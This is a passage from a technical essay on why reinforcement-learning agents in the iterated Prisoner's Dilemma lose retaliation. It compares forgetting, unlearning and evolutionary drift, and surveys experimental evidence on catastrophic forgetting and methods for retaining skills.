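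The policy in the last row has learned to copy its partner. Cooperative rounds strengthen its retaliation, because practice at copying cooperation also makes it copy defection more reliably. If a network represented Tit-for-Tat this way, stable cooperation would not weaken its retaliation.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested a similar model experimentally. Their agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its input is −c on the way out and +c on the return trip, and its probability of moving right is a logistic function of a bias plus a weight times this input. They trained it first on the return trip alone, then on the whole task. The smaller c was, the more the agent forgot the return trip while learning the way out, because with weak inputs it had come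 to rely on the bias. The formula predicts this too, because the inner product between the two phases is 1 − c². Forgetting was also worse when the apple was further away and the agent took longer to reach the return trip.

The agent has no partner, and the researchers chose its inputs. But the experiment confirms the mechanism in a model almost identical to the worked example and shows that the mechanism depends on the encoding.

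It is harder to say which row a large network would resemble. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) measures how closely the internal features of different text samples align in two language models, on a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means unrelated. The averages were 0.61 and 0.66, and no pair fell below zero. The paper proves that when features align like this, one component of each update raises the probability of the rewarded word most, whatever the context. If that component dominated, rewarding cooperation after cooperation would also encourage cooperation after defection, as in the first two rows. A second component, which depends on how the features change, can be more selective.

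### What slows, stops or speeds up the drift

The example used exact gradients, but real agents estimate them from samples. If the agent in the example knows its average return accurately and cooperates 98% of the time, about 98% of its expected drift comes from the 2% of rounds in which it defects and earns less. Its tendency to retaliate therefore weakens in occasional large steps, and there is a 16% chance that it never defects in a batch of 100 rounds and so takes none of these steps.

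Random errors in the estimated advantage also move the bias. They are as likely to raise it as to lower it, but their effect fades more slowly than the drift. As the bias falls from −4 to −6, the drift becomes about seven times weaker, while the typical random push becomes only 2.7 times weaker. Two runs with identical settings could therefore end up with quite different levels of retaliation late in training.

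The choice of optimizer may matter more. Adam and similar methods divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce sizeable steps. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, studies how this affects words that a language model seldom sees. With plain gradient descent, the downward push on a rare word weakens as its probability falls. With sign descent, an extreme version of these methods in which every step has the same size, the score of a word that never occurs keeps falling at a constant rate.

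Defection after cooperation is rare in training, much like a rare word in a language model's training data. Under plain gradient descent, the bias in the example takes 20 times as long to go from −4 to −7 as from −2 to −4. Under sign descent with exact gradients, it would take only 1.5 times as long. Adam falls between the two, so the table may overstate the slowdown for agents trained with it.

Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. If the bonus has weight τ and the advantage is A, the best policy has a finite bias of −A/τ, and the drift stops there. A bonus a quarter the size of the advantage would stop the bias at −4 and leave retaliation at 50%. With a bonus a hundredth the size of the advantage, the bias would head for −100, which would eliminate retaliation. Mei and colleagues prove that a lookup-table policy approaches its resting point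 exponentially fast. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends this result to policies with shared linear features, under conditions on those features. An entropy bonus therefore preserves retaliation only if it is large enough to make the agent noticeably less cooperative.

A penalty for departing from an earlier policy works similarly. In the example, applying this penalty on cooperative rounds, with the same weight as the advantage, would stop the bias at −3. Applying it to stored post-defection states would protect retaliation directly, with little loss of cooperation. Replaying old data can also keep the old behaviour above a minimum level. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, for a simplified model of supervised training, that the share of old behaviour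 falls to zero when training uses only new data but settles at λ when old samples make up a fraction λ of the data.

Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, pulls the bias back towards zero and eventually halts the drift. But it also shrinks w, and without post-defection rounds nothing increases w again. If w has halved by the time the bias reaches −4, the probability of retaliating is 12% instead of 50%. Once w reaches zero, the agent responds to defection exactly as it does to cooperation. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports a comparable imbalance in language models, where stronger weight decay hurt predictions of rare words much more than those of common ones. Even a lookup table loses its protection if the decay applies to entries the agent isn't using. A retaliation score of 2 would shrink towards 0, and the probability of retaliating would fall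 from 88% towards 50%.

Finally, a few defections may still occur. If retaliating after a defection has the same advantage as cooperating has elsewhere, retaliation holds steady at a bias of −4 when 3.4% of training rounds follow a defection, and at −5 when 1.7% do. For the Pavlov pair in the previous section, the share of rounds following a defection was above both thresholds when 5% of moves were random, but far below them when 0.1% were. Ordinary exploration could therefore maintain retaliation during training, and the drift would begin after the experimenter reduced exploration.

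### How value learners differ

A Q-learner's estimates have finite correct values, so its drift eventually stops. Suppose an agent values cooperating in CC at 27 because its partner used to defect occasionally, but stable cooperation has raised the true value to 30. If the network computes this value from a shared bias plus a weight active only after defection, correcting the error raises the bias by 3, which also raises the value of cooperating in CD by 3. The error in CC is then zero, so the drift stops.

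Retaliation survives only if the agent preferred it by a large enough margin. An agent that rated retaliating 4 points above cooperating in CD still prefers to retaliate, but one with a 2-point margin now prefers to cooperate. A Q-learner that mostly takes its highest-rated action can therefore go from retaliating reliably to not retaliating at all within a few updates, whereas a policy-gradient learner loses the habit gradually. If the agent had instead overestimated the value of cooperating, it would lower its estimate everywhere, which would make retaliation more secure.

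In practice, a Q-learner's errors rarely stay at zero because exploration and changing partners keep producing new ones. When two actions have nearly equal values in one state, a small spillover from an update in another state is enough to reverse the preference between them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single update changed a deep Q-network's preferred action in about 10% of states in Atari games. However, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that Q-learning updates spill over to nearby states much less than supervised ones do. Random reversals of preference could restore retaliation as easily as remove it.

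### When defection pays again

So far the partner has kept retaliating, which makes cooperation worthwhile. If both agents are learning, both may lose the habit of retaliating. With the payoffs and discount factor used earlier, defecting once gains 1 point, and retaliation takes away 2.7. Cooperation is the better choice only while the partner retaliates more than 1/2.7 = 37% of the time. In the worked example, the retaliation rate falls below 37% when the bias is about −4.5 and the agents are cooperating 99% of the time.

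The outcome depends on the training setup. If one policy plays against a copy of itself and its estimates are always up to date, the advantage of cooperating shrinks to zero as retaliation approaches 37%, and the drift stops there. With two separate learners, this balance is unstable. If one retaliates slightly more than 37% of the time and the other slightly less, the weaker retaliator still faces a partner that punishes defection, so it keeps drifting towards unconditional cooperation. The stronger one now gets more reward by defecting, so its bias starts to rise. The gap widens until one agent is exploiting the other.

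Agents that still expect punishment at its old rate would be slow to defect, so retaliation could fall well below 37% before any of them takes advantage. The longer this takes, the more an agent stands to gain when it finally defects. The drift mentioned earlier is the evolutionary counterpart of this process.

Once defection returns, the victim encounters post-defection states again and can relearn retaliation. This can be quick if w is still intact, because raising the bias from −5 to −3 increases retaliation from 27% to 73% but unprovoked defection only from 0.7% to 4.7%. If weight decay has erased w, the agent has to relearn to respond differently to defection and cooperation. Policy-gradient learners are also slow to recover a response they have almost stopped using, because they seldom try it. When an agent retaliates only 5% of the time, its retaliation score rises about a fifth as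 fast as at 50%.

The closest single-agent evidence for such a cycle comes from Lipton and colleagues. Their deep Q-networks learned to avoid disasters but kept returning to them for as long as training continued. Large penalties did not prevent this, because the networks stopped learning from them once the replay buffer had dropped the records. Unlike a disaster, which penalizes the agent every time, defecting against a partner that has forgotten how to retaliate is rewarded at first, which gives the defector time to make a habit of it.

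Recovery is therefore not certain. Interference also works in reverse. In the worked example, whenever post-defection rounds raise the retaliation score, the score for unprovoked defection rises by half as much. Against a partner that now defects persistently, the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so both scores can keep rising until the pair settles into mutual defection.

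## Losing retaliation without forgetting: costly punishment and neutral drift

A lookup-table learner cannot forget how to retaliate, but it can learn to stop retaliating if leaving a defection unpunished earns more reward. In a population whose members copy one another, retaliation can also disappear by chance, without any agent changing its response.

### Why retaliating against Tit-for-Tat doesn't pay

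Suppose two agents play Tit-for-Tat with the payoffs used so far (4, 3, 1 and 0), and one defects once by accident. The other agent is now in state CD. Its partner will cooperate in the next round whatever the agent does, because the partner copies the agent's last move, which was to cooperate.

If the agent retaliates, it earns 4. The partner then retaliates in turn just as the agent goes back to cooperating, which earns the agent 0. The two continue to alternate, and the agent's earnings of 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on are worth

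4 + 4γ² + 4γ⁴ + … = 4/(1 − γ²)

If the agent forgives the defection, both players cooperate from then on, so forgiving is worth 3/(1 − γ). Retaliating is worth 4/(1 − γ²), so forgiving is better whenever 3(1 + γ) > 4, or γ > 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, forgiving is worth 30 and retaliating 21.1.

One third is also the discount factor above which cooperating is the best reply to Tit-for-Tat. The two thresholds match because a Tit-for-Tat partner responds only to the agent's last move. The agent cooperated in both CC and CD, so its prospects are the same in both states, and retaliating lowers its return as much as an unprovoked defection would. In DC and DD the partner is about to defect, but a patient agent still does best to cooperate and end the feud. Always-Cooperate is therefore its best reply to Tit-for-Tat, and the partner's retaliation teaches it not to defect, even in retaliation.

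The agent learns this only if it sometimes tries forgiving. Suppose its partner used to always defect, so the agent values retaliating in CD at 10 and forgiving at 9. The partner now plays Tit-for-Tat, and the agent already values mutual cooperation at 30. As the feuds continue, the estimate for retaliating climbs towards 21.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each attempt at forgiving moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 30, so forgiving becomes the preferred response after at most nine attempts.

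Agents have many chances to make those attempts during a feud. If each agent picks a random move 5% of the time, a feud lasts about 20 rounds on average, and the agent is in CD for half of them. Accidents therefore gradually eliminate retaliation here, whereas they preserved it in the logistic example because that calculation assumed that retaliating increased the agent's reward.

### Why it does pay against Pavlov

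A Pavlov player that defects by accident earns 4, counts this as a win, and defects again. It will go on defecting until the agent punishes it. If the agent punishes it at once, both defect for one round and then return to cooperation, so the agent earns 1, 3, 3 and so on. If it cooperates for one more round before punishing, it earns 0, 1, 3, 3 and so on. Punishing immediately is better by

(1 − 0) + γ(3 − 1) = 1 + 2γ

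This is positive at any discount factor, so accidents reinforce the punishment. The harder requirement is that neither agent should gain by defecting first. An unprovoked defection earns 4, then 1, then 3 per round, while cooperating earns 3 in every round. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 + 3γ ≥ 4 + γ, that is, if γ is at least 1/2.

The table below compares the two responses to an accidental defection for four strategies, at a discount factor of 0.9. In each row, both agents follow the same strategy from the next round on. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

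| Strategy of both agents | Value of punishing | Value of letting it pass | Advantage of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 21.1 | 30 | −8.9 |
| Pavlov | 28 | 25.2 | 2.8 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Always-Cooperate | 31 | 30 | 1 |

The last row has little to do with the accident, because defecting against an unconditional cooperator gains a point in any state. Always-Cooperate therefore doesn't last as the shared strategy of two learners either. Among strategies that remember one round, Bertrand and colleagues list only three that are best replies to themselves in every state and so can be end points of Q-learning in self-play: Always-Defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Of these, only Pavlov both cooperates and recovers from accidents.

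### How Q-learners reach Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues also prove that Q-learners can move from mutual defection to Pavlov. Their agent uses a single lookup table to choose both players' moves, and it must start with optimistic estimates of the value of cooperating. For the payoffs here and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions require the starting value of cooperating to be between 10 and 19.5 after DD, and between 19.5 and 30 after CC.

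Without exploration, both players start by defecting, and the estimate for defecting after DD sinks towards 10, the value of mutual defection. Once it falls below the optimistic estimate for cooperating, both players cooperate. They still prefer to defect after CC, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers the estimate for defecting after CC until it drops below the estimate for cooperating there. From then on, both players cooperate after CC.

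The two players always make the same move in this process, so CD and DC never occur. The finished policy retaliates in CD only because defection started with the higher value in every state of the table. In a forced-deviation test, the agent would retaliate even though it had never practised doing so and no reward had shaped that response.

An agent that explores sometimes reaches those states by accident. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if exploration and the learning rate are small enough, the agent very probably reaches either Pavlov or the alternating strategy that precedes it. Too much exploration makes Pavlov unstable, and in their simulations no run cooperated when the agent took its less preferred action 20% of the time. By their formulas, Pavlov becomes unstable above about 10% for the payoffs here. Punishing a defection is still worthwhile at that level, so increasing exploration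 destabilizes cooperation before it removes the incentive to punish.

They also trained a small neural network, first briefly against a random opponent and then in self-play. The network first learned to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC. It started defecting after CD only at around iteration 6,000, completing the Pavlov policy. Retaliation can therefore emerge in a network after cooperation does, as long as accidents continue. Exploration never fell below 1%, so the experiment doesn't test whether retaliation would last once accidents stopped.

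The proofs depend on self-play. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which two separate learners switched between several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time. An experimenter's choice of partner matters because a patient agent will learn not to retaliate against a scripted Tit-for-Tat partner that occasionally makes mistakes, but will learn to retaliate against a scripted Pavlov partner.

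### Drift when nobody defects

Once accidents stop, the rewards no longer favour either response. Evolutionary game theorists have studied this situation in populations where each member plays a fixed strategy. Higher-earning strategies spread through reproduction or imitation, and occasional mutations introduce new ones. Tit-for-Tat and Always-Cooperate earn the same in a population without defectors, so their shares change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. A single Always-Cooperate player among N − 1 Tit-for-Tat players eventually takes over the population with probability 1/N.

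The population becomes vulnerable well before that. With a discount factor of 0.9, Always-Defect earns 40 against an unconditional cooperator and 13 against a Tit-for-Tat player, while cooperators of either type earn 30 from each other. Defectors can spread once fewer than 37% of the population retaliate, the same threshold as for a single partner in the previous section.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every strategy without random choices is vulnerable to drift, not just Tit-for-Tat. A mutant can behave exactly like the residents when it meets them and differ only in its response to some third strategy. For example, a player that retaliates only after two defections in a row behaves just like Tit-for-Tat among cooperators. If a few players arrive who defect in the first round and copy their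 partner afterwards, Tit-for-Tat gets into a feud with them and earns 18.9 points, while the more tolerant player loses one round, then cooperates and earns 27. The opening defection has the same effect as the accident in the earlier calculation.

A reply, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. Mistakes cause every response to be used sometimes, so selection can act on all of them. To be stable, the strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit-for-Tat fails this test because forgiving an accidental defection is better than retaliating. With the payoffs used here, Pavlov passes if the discount factor is above one half.

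### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied what happens after the drift. They modelled finite populations of Always-Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Always-Cooperate players, with mutation between all three. The populations cycled from Always-Defect to Tit-for-Tat to Always-Cooperate and back, but they could spend nearly all their time close to Tit-for-Tat. A researcher who tested such a population at a random moment would probably find retaliation intact, even though the population repeatedly loses it.

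Even a small payoff penalty for retaliators turns drift into selection against them. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) models an infinitely large population with deterministic equations. If Tit-for-Tat carries no penalty, the population nearly always settles into some mixture of Tit-for-Tat and Always-Cooperate. If keeping track of their partner's moves slightly lowers Tit-for-Tat players' payoff, every such mixture moves towards Always-Cooperate, and defectors then take over. Weight decay has a similar effect in a neural network.

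Toupo and colleagues then added mutation from one strategy to another. They tried each of the six possible one-way mutations separately, and in every case some combinations of mutation rate and cost produced endless cycles instead of permanent defection.

Mistakes put Tit-for-Tat at a further disadvantage. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated that two Tit-for-Tat players who make occasional mistakes earn the average of the four payoffs in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. That average is 2 per round with the payoffs used here. An unconditional cooperator facing a Tit-for-Tat player earns nearly 3, because it never prolongs a cycle of retaliation. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains in the same way why Always-Cooperate easily invades Tit-for-Tat when players make errors. Always-Cooperate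 spreads here by selection rather than neutral drift, and its spread is the evolutionary counterpart of unlearning retaliation.

The 2007 model describes large populations with rare mutations. When the available strategies are Always-Cooperate, Always-Defect and Tit-for-Tat, almost the whole population ends up playing Always-Defect. If Pavlov is also available, it wins when cooperation is productive enough. In the version of the game that Imhof and colleagues mainly studied, a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, and Pavlov wins if b/c is above 2. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to a ratio of 3. At that ratio, their calculation for a population of 10,000 gives Pavlov a share that rounds to 100%.

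Nowak and Sigmund pointed out in 1993 that Pavlov resists drift because it exploits unconditional cooperators. In 1992, they had concluded that Tit-for-Tat helps cooperation get started but does not last. This is consistent with the 2007 model, in which Tit-for-Tat never wins but makes it easier for Pavlov to displace defectors.

### Does the drift depend on having only a few strategies?

Adding more strategies to a model with only three or four would not produce a retaliator that resists drift, provided that players make no mistakes and the game is likely enough to continue. García and van Veelen (2016) proved this in *In and out of equilibrium I*. Whatever equilibrium the population is playing, some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage, which they call an indirect invasion.

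García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how to check this in simulations. They used the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a 75% chance of another round. Each player's strategy was a machine that moves between internal states in response to its partner's moves, with no limit on the number of states. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a state's move or redirect a transition. Populations of 512 and 1,024 players started from universal defection, then cycled between defection and cooperation.

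To find out what drove the cycles, they recorded which strategies made up at least 90% of the population and classified each departure from an equilibrium. They counted a departure as an indirect invasion if neutral mutants spread first and a mutant with an advantage followed. They report that in their 2016 simulations, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of departures in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

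Indirect invasions also lead populations out of defection. Among defectors, a player that defects first and then copies its partner behaves just like Always-Defect, so its willingness to reciprocate cooperation goes unused. If enough of these players accumulate by drift, a strategy that opens with cooperation can get them to cooperate.

*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* examines simulated strategies that evolved to cooperate with copies of themselves at least 80% of the time. When players made no errors, these strategies differed considerably in how likely they were to cooperate after a defection. One would expect this if selection had little influence on responses that the players seldom used.

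### Defectors that keep retaliation useful

A supply of persistent defectors can stop the drift. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023, *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*) simulated populations whose members either imitate a higher-scoring player or, with a small probability, switch to a random strategy. Cooperation was greatest at a moderate mutation rate, around 1% to 3% in a population of 100 players who responded only to their partner's last move. At a rate of 0.01%, defectors were the most common type.

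They traced the effect using three strategies: Always-Defect, Always-Cooperate and a generous version of Tit-for-Tat that forgives a defection 10% of the time. When mutations were rare, defectors disappeared between mutations, the population drifted from generous Tit-for-Tat to Always-Cooperate, and defectors then took over. When mutations were more frequent, a few defectors were always present. Generous Tit-for-Tat lost less to them than Always-Cooperate did, so selection limited the spread of Always-Cooperate. The benefit of moderate mutation disappeared when only Always-Defect and generous Tit-for-Tat were available, which is good evidence that the benefit came from blocking the drift.

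Mistakes undermine Tit-for-Tat because a player that defects by mistake and then returns to cooperation rewards forgiveness. A player that always defects instead rewards retaliation, since its victim gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for retaliating. Exploration by a cooperative partner mostly produces mistakes, so an experimenter who wants to preserve retaliation in agents that play Tit-for-Tat would do better to add some players that always defect than to raise the exploration rate.

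### How far the analogy with a single learner goes

When a population has no defectors or an agent never encounters defection, the reward is the same no matter how they would respond to defection, so the reward does nothing to maintain that response.

But a mutation can alter a response that nobody is using, whereas a gradient update starts from a state the agent has visited or stored. Noise in cooperative rounds can therefore change the response to defection only through interference. Losing retaliation this way is still forgetting, even if the direction of the change is random.

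The loss of retaliation is often not random. In the logistic example, cooperative training steadily lowered retaliation, whereas neutral drift is as likely to make retaliators more common as less common. A closer evolutionary parallel is one of the six cases that Toupo and colleagues studied, in which Tit-for-Tat players mutate into unconditional cooperators but not the other way round. Depending on the mutation rate and the cost of Tit-for-Tat, the population becomes all defectors, reaches a steady mixture, or cycles.

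Populations and single agents also recover from defection differently. When defectors invade a mixed population, some members still retaliate, and they can multiply. A single agent has only one policy, so it must relearn whatever it has lost. If two learners end up always defecting, no mutant arrives to restart cooperation. They need exploration or something like the optimistic starting values in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues.

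The evolutionary models apply directly when developers train a population of agents by copying the better performers and randomly altering the copies. Retaliation can then drift out of the population even if every agent uses a lookup table. If unconditional cooperators get more reward than retaliators, as they sometimes do in populations of learning agents, selection removes retaliation faster than drift would.

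### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the training.

| Change to the training | Unlearning | Drift between agents | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace networks with lookup tables | Loss continues | Loss continues | Loss stops |
| Stop agents from copying each other | Loss continues | Loss stops | Loss continues |
| Discard all experience from post-defection states | Loss stops | Loss continues | Loss continues |
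| Repeat the run with new random seeds | Same direction each time | Direction varies | Often the same direction, depending on how the network represents the states |
| Add committed defectors | Retaliation recovers | Retaliation recovers | Loss slows or reverses |

Adding defectors is the least informative of these changes because all three explanations predict some improvement. Stopping the copying is the most direct test for drift, but distinguishing unlearning from forgetting requires the other changes.

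An experimenter can also check whether the agent's new response is a mistake by running the game forward twice from the same point after a forced defection, making the agent retaliate in one run and cooperate in the other, and comparing its discounted earnings. Against a Tit-for-Tat partner, an agent that otherwise always cooperates would earn 28.3 by retaliating once and 30 by forgiving, so unlearning is a plausible explanation. Against a Pavlov partner, it would earn 28 by retaliating once and nothing by continuing to cooperate, because the partner would keep defecting.

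Reward is therefore an unlikely cause if an agent lost retaliation while training with a Pavlov partner. The comparison has to use a checkpoint of the partner from when retaliation disappeared, because a partner that is still learning may have changed its strategy since then.

Forgetting and unlearning can also happen together, most obviously in a network that trains with a Tit-for-Tat partner. To estimate how much each contributes to the loss of retaliation, an experimenter could train a lookup-table learner and a network against the same scripted partner, with accidental defections in the same rounds. Any loss in the lookup table must be unlearning. A larger loss in the network would suggest interference, although the network might also unlearn faster because it generalizes from each accident. Retraining the network without the post-defection samples would help to separate the two.

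## Single-agent experiments on rarely visited states

When an agent trains alone in a fixed environment, its skills can't be lost through population drift, and no partner can change the reward for an action. If the agent stops doing something that still earns reward, the most likely cause is forgetting. The experiments below don't involve retaliation, but they include close analogues of both things an agent can lose: its expectation that defecting will be punished, and its own response when a partner defects.

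### Forgetting a danger

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show a network forgetting a danger. The player starts in the middle half of a hill whose positions run from 0 to 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 up or down, with random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it goes beyond 1, it falls off the top and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb until the edge is close, then step back whenever the player gets any closer.

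A deep Q-network quickly learned to do this, but with further training it ended up always moving up. Stepping back near the edge still earned more in the long run than falling off, so the agent had not unlearned it. The same kind of network also kept failing at Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. Its failures settled at a constant rate per turn.

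The remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that disaster will follow state s within a few steps. After each disaster, the learner puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from each. The Q-network then learns from the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

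where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Disasters are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep all of them. In Adventure Seeker, where the danger buffer took the last five states before each fall, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Five steps of warning sometimes came too late in Cart-Pole, so there Lipton and colleagues used twenty. They also proved that an accurate fear model costs little. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε.

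Lipton and colleagues tried replaying catastrophic states more often when updating an ordinary Q-network, but it did no better. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that agents return to a danger only because their training data contain too few examples of it. The researchers suggest that the agent also has to learn about the states leading up to the disaster.

The expectation of retaliation has a similar structure, because the punishment for defecting arrives a round late. With the payoffs and discount factor used earlier, defecting against a Tit-for-Tat partner brings an immediate reward of 4, and the punishment enters only through the value of the next state, DC. That value is 27, so defecting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 27 = 28.3, compared with 30 for cooperating. If training on cooperative rounds pushed the estimate for DC above 28.9, the agent would prefer to defect no matter how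 often it replayed the defection, unless it also replayed the punishment.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a disaster. The fear model raised scores in all three, but this is weaker evidence about forgetting because its penalty also speeds up learning. In Freeway, the ordinary network never scored in the time allowed, so it had no successful policy to forget. In Seaquest, agents with the fear model scored more but lost lives about as often.

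In Adventure Seeker, each fall gives the agent new data about the edge, but an agent that handles a place badly and then avoids it gets no new data to correct its behavior. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) shows this in a small grid of four rooms. The agent starts in the top left room and must reach a goal in the bottom right one. The best policy usually goes through the top right room, but continues through the bottom left one if random movements have taken the agent there.

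The agent was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an on-policy method that limits how far each update can change the policy. By iteration 50, its value network was overestimating the value of positions along the left wall. By iteration 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom left room, and between iterations 80 and 90 its competence there collapsed. Overall performance then recovered, but only because the agent kept out of the room. It never gathered the data that would have corrected its estimates, and it still handled the room badly at the end of training.

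Sandhu and Parr's alternative evaluates one policy for several rounds while a second policy collects the data. The agent trained this way kept exploring the room and learned the best policy. The demonstration is small, but a cooperator's outdated expectation of punishment could last for the same reason.

### Forgetting a skill before it is needed

Wołczyk and colleagues studied the loss of a behavior that the agent itself must perform. They divide the states of a task into near states, which the agent visits from the start, and far states, which it can reach only by passing through the near ones. Their agents are already competent in the far states when they begin fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. For a pair of cooperating agents, mutual cooperation is a near state, and the states after a defection are far.

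The smallest example has two states and a single parameter θ. In the near state, the agent moves to the far state with probability θ. In the far state, it stays there with probability 2|θ − 0.5|. The reward is 1 for every step that ends in the far state, 0 for waiting in the near state, and −1 for leaving the far state. At θ = 0, the agent behaves perfectly in the far state but never moves there from the near state. At θ = 1, it behaves perfectly in both states, and its return is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9.

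Starting from θ = 0 in the near state, training raises θ, which makes the agent less likely to stay in the far state. Training gets stuck at θ = 0.11, where the agent stays only 78% of the time and its return is 2.22. To reach θ = 1, it would have to pass through θ = 0.5, where the agent always leaves the far state immediately and its return is about 0.34. Training gets stuck because one parameter controls both responses. A lack of data isn't the cause, since the calculation uses exact gradients that take both states into account.

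In a second version, the agent starts close to the best policy, but waiting in the near state earns 0.99, almost as much as moving on. A small initial error is then enough for training to move the agent away from that policy, to θ = 0.08, where its return is 9.93 instead of 10. As with lost retaliation, someone monitoring only the agent's reward would hardly notice the change in behaviour.

The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a maze of rooms. Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game, starting in the first room. Throughout fine-tuning, they placed the agent in Room 7 and recorded how often it succeeded there. A forced-deviation test similarly places an agent in a post-defection state.

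The agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably during the first 20 million steps, before it started reaching that room in normal play. The agent was not collecting any rewards there, so they can't have caused the drop. Its success rate rose once it started reaching Room 7, but did not return to the original level.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. At the start, it could do the last two tasks every time. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate on the last task was zero, although its policy still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. After learning the first two tasks, it had to relearn the last two slowly, and overall it did no better than an agent that started from scratch.

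The robot's network had a separate output layer for each task, so practice with the hammer did not change the last task's output layer. The damage must have come through the hidden layers that all the tasks shared, whereas in the logistic example two sections ago it came through a shared bias at the output. The robot results suggest that giving a network separate outputs for states that follow a defection would not be enough to protect retaliation.

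Forgetting depended on the order of the tasks. When the two familiar tasks came first, the agent practised them from the beginning and did not forget them. When they came last, it forgot more as the number of unfamiliar tasks before them increased. Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much of the possible head start over an untrained agent the fine-tuned agent kept. With one unfamiliar task first, it kept 28% on the peg task and 18% on the final pushing task. With four, it kept 3% on the peg task and none on the pushing task. The individual estimates are imprecise, but the trend is the same for both tasks.

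They also fine-tuned a large network that had learned to play NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, by imitating a rule-based program. Its score fell from about 5,200 points to 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch. It rarely left the first level, so it had lost more than the skills needed for later levels. Tests that began from saved games on level 4 showed that it had lost those skills too.

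### Which protections worked

Wołczyk and colleagues compared four ways of preserving the old skills. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old policy. Behavioural cloning stores states from the original training and penalizes the agent for departing from its old policy in them. Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the states the agent currently visits. Episodic memory reserves part of the replay buffer, here 10%, for old experience.

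| Method | NetHack score | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | Forgets Room 7 | No better than starting from scratch |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | Keeps Room 7, but overall score levels off early | Third best |
| Behavioural cloning | 7,610 | Best | Best, completing all four tasks 80% of the time |
| Kickstarting | 10,588 | Fails | Fails |
| Episodic memory | Not tested | Not tested | Second best |

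Kickstarting did best in NetHack, where the original policy was already reasonable in the near states. It failed in the other two environments because it made the agent copy the original policy in near states, where that policy had never learned what to do. Agents that already cooperate are more like the NetHack agent in how well their original policy handles the near states.

Even in NetHack, kickstarting had trouble preserving one rarely used skill. One branch of the dungeon has Sokoban levels, where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders into pits. The agent did not reach these levels early in fine-tuning, so the penalty never applied there, and its performance on them suffered. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the puzzles, using stored games. A penalty that applies only during cooperative play could likewise protect retaliation against defection only indirectly, through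 shared parameters.

With the robot arm, behavioural cloning still worked well with only 100 stored examples, although performance on the old tasks dropped more at the start. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried nine combinations of network width and depth and found no clear relation between network size and forgetting.

In the NetHack comparison, the researchers also turned off the entropy bonus when they used a retention method, so some of the improvement might come from that change. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the same broad result appeared in three quite different environments.

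*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020) reports a similar problem. The agent learned from recordings of people trying to obtain a diamond, which takes a long chain of intermediate steps. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning made it complete the early steps more often and the later ones much less often, even though the rewards for later steps were up to 128 times as large. Its average score fell from 16.2 to 2.9. Using replay and separate networks for choosing actions and estimating values brought the score back up to 15.7. Adding Rolnick and colleagues' penalty for departing from old action probabilities and value estimates raised it to 37.5.

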